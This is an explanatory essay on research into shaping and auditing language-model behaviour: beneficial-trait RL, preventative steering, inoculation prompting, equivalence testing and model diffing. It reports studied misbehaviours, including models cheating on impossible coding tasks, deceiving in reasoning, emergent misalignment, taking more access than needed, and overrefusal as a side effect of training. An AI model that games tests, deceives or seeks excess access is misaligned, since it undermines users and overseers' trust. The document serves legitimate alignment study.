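The spread of a trained behaviour can be useful when that behaviour is good. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 subjects, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In a conversation about truthfulness, for example, a model might earn marks for withdrawing a medical claim it couldn't verify.

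These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

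Another model's 5% contained only health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests and had one significant decline. The table shows four of the tests on other subjects, with scores as percentages, where higher is better.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
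| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The large improvement on coding shows that training on health can affect a model's behaviour on a very different subject. But both tasks reward honesty, so they are more closely related than insecure code and hostile views about humans.

To find out whether the conversations or the rewards caused the improvement, the team trained another model on the same conversations from all the subjects but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did no better than the baseline on ten representative tests, while the model with the original rewards improved significantly on seven of them. The rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the improvement.

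As a side effect, this training raised the model's refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is often appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions that both models answered. It also matched or exceeded the baseline's scores on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

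The good behaviour may also resist later harmful training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score for general misalignment fell by 0.08 in the model already trained on beneficial traits through reinforcement learning and by 0.36 in the comparison model. However, the comparison model hadn't had this reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

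### Steering during training instead of afterwards

A developer may need to train a model on data that brings out an unwanted trait, but want to keep the trait from spreading. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented information as fact). The developer can subtract a trait's vector while the finished model runs, as in ordinary steering, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

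Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose the training answers show the trait at level 5 and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own level by 4. If steering adds those 4 units during training, the model already matches the trait level in the data, so training doesn't change the weights to raise it. When the developer removes the steering vector, the model returns to level 1. If steering adds only 3 units, training changes the weights to add the remaining one, and the model ends at level 2.

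Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught the model 1,000 facts about events that occurred after its original training ended. It initially answered about 6% of questions on these facts correctly, presumably by inferring the answers from older facts. Learning new facts can increase hallucination, because the model has to state things that its earlier training gave it no reason to believe. Both methods brought hallucination back to its original level, but they had different drawbacks.

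| Method | Correct answers on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | — |
| Steering after training | 37% | Much lower |
| Steering during training | 79% | Preserved |

Steering after training has to suppress the trait in a model whose weights have already changed, and it seems to disrupt the new facts and older knowledge as well. Steering during training lets the weights adapt to it, which may be why it did less damage, although the model's score on the new facts still fell by 14 points.

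When Chen and Arditi trained on data that didn't encourage sycophancy or hallucination, steering during training lowered both scores from their original levels to about zero. In the example above, this is like supplying 4 units when the data requires none, so training shifts the weights in the opposite direction. The lower scores might be welcome, but a developer who wanted to leave the trait alone would have changed it.

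General knowledge is not the only thing that could change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, with and without preventative steering. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering. Compliance is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model went along with.

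| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Compliance without steering | Compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without steering, the hallucination scores were close to 100%, so steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores moved by about 2 points at most as the steering strength varied, and the answers stayed coherent, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change. Some of the change may have restored refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. For instance, Llama's compliance was 61% after training on that data and only 8% after training on data that encouraged sycophancy.

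Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the harmful requests in XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. Hallucination may have fallen so little partly because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

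### Instructions that account for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea without changing the activations directly. In the training examples, the developer includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in Spanish and all capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals.

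The method may work because the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no trait with probability p pushes up the trait's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then lowers 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push towards Spanish is about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays the same.

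The same reasoning suggests another explanation for the experiment with the teaching request. If a user asks for flawed code, the model is already likely to write it, so training the model to do so should change its general character little. This is compatible with the explanation based on intent, because the request both makes the flawed code likely and gives it an innocent purpose.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This almost eliminated misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and on general tests of alignment and instruction-following they did not do significantly worse than models trained without the instruction. A similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code didn't have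 this benefit, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

Models trained with the instruction still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, and so did models trained on the teaching version of the data. One such prompt only mentioned writing code (the paper gives it as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another). The training may have tied the unwanted trait to a type of prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. In the Spanish experiment, the instruction had the side effect of making GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen with a small Qwen model.

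The instruction also has to bring out the unwanted trait in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that do this more strongly give better results. Ideally, the instruction would produce as much of the trait as the training data contains and have little effect on the trait the developer wants. That can be difficult with a safety-trained model. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to behave badly often failed to bring out emergent misalignment, perhaps because the model refused them. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor", worked better.

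A weak instruction might also explain why the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, which had no instruction to mention goblins. But Tan and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a way to make the unwanted trait harder to bring out by accident. The developer adds the instruction only to training examples that contain the trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that tell the model not to follow the instruction. This should teach the model to show the trait only when it receives the instruction itself. The developer has to know which examples contain the trait to use this method.

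## How to show that nothing else changed

Many studies of targeted changes report no significant difference in other abilities, as Tan and colleagues did after testing inoculation prompting. This can mean that any change was tiny, or that the test was too small to detect a large one.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 500 medical questions wrong, and a friendlier version gets 110 of another 500 wrong. The rise in the error rate from 20% to 22% isn't statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval, a range of changes compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.2. A developer who concluded that accuracy hadn't changed might release a model with an error rate 6 points higher.

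### Testing for equivalence

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing, which has a long history in drug trials. The researcher first chooses a margin, m, within which a change would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true change is above +m and one of the hypothesis that it is below −m. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude that the change lies within the margin. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m gives the same answer.

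Here are some possible results for a margin of one point:

| 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.8 | Equivalent |
| −2.2 to +6.2 | Inconclusive |
| +0.2 to +0.9 | A real change, but within the margin |
| +1.5 to +4.0 | A change larger than the margin |

Researchers have to choose the margin by judgment, because no formula can supply it. A one-point rise in medical errors may matter a great deal, while a one-point rise in the use of tables probably doesn't. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to set the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect they would care about. Otherwise they could widen it until the result passed.

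Developers seldom state in advance how large a change they would accept, at least for compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged. None stated such a margin, and ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible".

### How many questions it takes

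Suppose a developer wants to show that a 20% error rate has moved by less than one point. The two models answer separate sets of questions, and the true change is zero. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of tools for planning clinical trials, use a formula that one can write as

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p)/m²

Here n is the number of questions per model, p is the error rate and m is the margin. The 1.645 allows a 5% error in each one-sided test. The 1.282 gives the test 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of passing. The result can fail by being too high or too low, so the 20% chance of failure splits into 10% on each side. With p = 0.2 and m = 0.01,

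n = 2 × 8.56 × 0.16/0.0001 ≈ 27,400

With that many questions, the 90% interval extends about 0.56 points on either side of the measured change. The interval fits inside the margin if the measured change is within 0.44 points of zero, which happens 80% of the time when the true change is zero. If the true change were half a point, the developer would need about 79,000 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers. When both are right or both are wrong, the question adds nothing to the difference between them, so the noise comes only from questions on which they disagree. The formula becomes

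n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m²

where d is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right.

| Margin | Separate questions, per model | Shared questions, 10% disagreement | Shared questions, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27,400 | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| 2 points | 6,900 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 340 | 170 |

Singh's tables give sample sizes about 28% lower because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. The derivation in *Some theory on equivalence trials* gives a test of that size a 60% chance of passing when the true change is zero, not 80%.

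Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a difference between two models to be significant, it has to be about 11 points if they answer separate questions, 8 if they answer the same questions, and 2 to 4 if they answer the same questions and the results are averaged over several attempts.

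Repeated answers and reworded questions can't replace new questions, though. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the original test for emergent misalignment has only eight independent questions, however many answers the researchers collect.

A claim about many behaviours needs still more data. If a developer tests 20 behaviours and none has changed, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time when the tests are independent and each has 80% power. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions for each behaviour.

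### What an average can hide

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Singh compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and test. The scores were identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of the 145 the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A developer should therefore report the share of answers that changed in each direction, as well as the net change in score.

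An average score can also make an intervention appear to work when it has changed something else. Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours.

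A score can hide this. In an invented example, a model completes 100 sentences, and the bias score is the number of stereotypical completions divided by the number that are either stereotypical or counter-stereotypical.

| Completion | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 50 | 50 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 30 | 45 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 5 |
| Bias score | 62.5% | 52.6% |

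The bias score falls by 10 points, although the model produces as many stereotypes as before. Raedler and colleagues define intervention fidelity as how closely an intervention's actual effects match the intended ones. A developer would have to report all three counts to measure it here.

Averaging over different behaviours causes a similar problem. In a small preliminary test, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and scored it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score didn't change, but the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than it needed, fell by about 18 points. On a new set of questions, it fell by 12 points.

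### Equivalent in one setting only

Even a properly run equivalence test applies only to the conditions the developer tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The table shows how much less often each version gave an acceptable answer on self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice.

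| Harmful share | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model scored 75%, equivalent to the comparison model within a margin of 3 points, though an unchanged model's results also varied by up to 3 points between servers. With reasoning off, the same model's score fell by 30 points. Many companies shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a test with reasoning on could miss a change that their users would see.

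*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) gives another example, in which steering made models rely more on a document supplied with the question. This helped when the document contained newer information than the model had learned. With no document, accuracy stayed about the same, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly fell only slightly. But when the document was irrelevant, accuracy dropped significantly with every steering method. Similarly, in the Oxford study of warmth, most benchmark scores hardly changed, but the models made more errors in conversation.

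### Searching for changes nobody expected

A developer can run an equivalence test only on a behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. Model diffing methods compare two versions of a model without a list of behaviours to check.

The simplest way is to compare what the two versions write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "this version uses more tables", and an AI judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

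When the team compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found changes that Google hadn't documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume the user was female, an assumption that never appeared explicitly in the answers to these prompts. It did detect that the training had the side effect of making answers shorter and less detailed.

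Rare changes are easy to miss when only a sample of conversations is checked. If a new behaviour appears in one conversation out of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no example.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for tendencies too weak to show up in a model's written answers. At each point in a text, a language model scores every token that could come next. The team ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary web pages, subtracted one set of scores from the other, and identified the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even on pages about something else. On models with planted biases, one such comparison found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

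In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models by their internal features. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features from the activations of two models. Their version reserves part of the list for features that only one model has. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found that only GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering this feature switched those refusals on and off.

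On artificial data where they knew the right answers, their version found more of the features unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also gave more false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature found in the fine-tuned model. The features may also describe the model inaccurately, as with the absorbed first-letter features.

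These methods can find a change but can't show that none occurred. A developer can judge how much an empty result means by planting known changes in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. If it finds a third of them, it would probably miss most real changes that are equally hard to detect.

### What a credible claim would report

Suppose a developer claims to have made a model friendlier without changing anything else. The table gives an invented example of what the developer could report.

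| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin | At most 1 point more or fewer medical errors, fixed before testing |
| Contexts | Single questions and long conversations, calm and upset users, five languages, reasoning on and off |
| Strengths | Every friendliness setting that users can choose, including the highest |
| Controls | The original model tested twice, and a copy trained on the same conversations with ordinary answers |
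| Behaviours sampled | 40 listed behaviours, how the developer chose them, and a search for others |

For each behaviour, the report would give the interval as well as a verdict. For example, on 8,600 shared medical questions, 439 answers became wrong and 421 became right. The error rate therefore rose by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +0.8. The result passes because the whole interval is within the one-point margin. Singh also recommends publishing the answer to every question, so that other people can repeat the test or apply a stricter margin.

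Each control addresses a different objection. Testing the original model twice shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. In Kaplan's study, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. Training a copy on ordinary answers separates the effect of friendliness from the effect of further training. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice shifted activations along a power-seeking direction, though it didn't make the model's answers more self-interested. Harmful advice then added a shift about half as large. For steering, random directions of the same strength similarly separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of steering in general. Testing a copy with a planted change shows whether the tests can detect one.

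The list of behaviours should include some unrelated to friendliness, such as arithmetic, and some close to it, such as correcting a user's mistake. It should also include any behaviour that failed its test or gave an inconclusive result. If 37 of the 40 pass, the developer can claim that those 37 stayed within their margins in the contexts and at the strengths tested. The other three need more data or a different intervention. The claim doesn't extend to behaviours outside the list.
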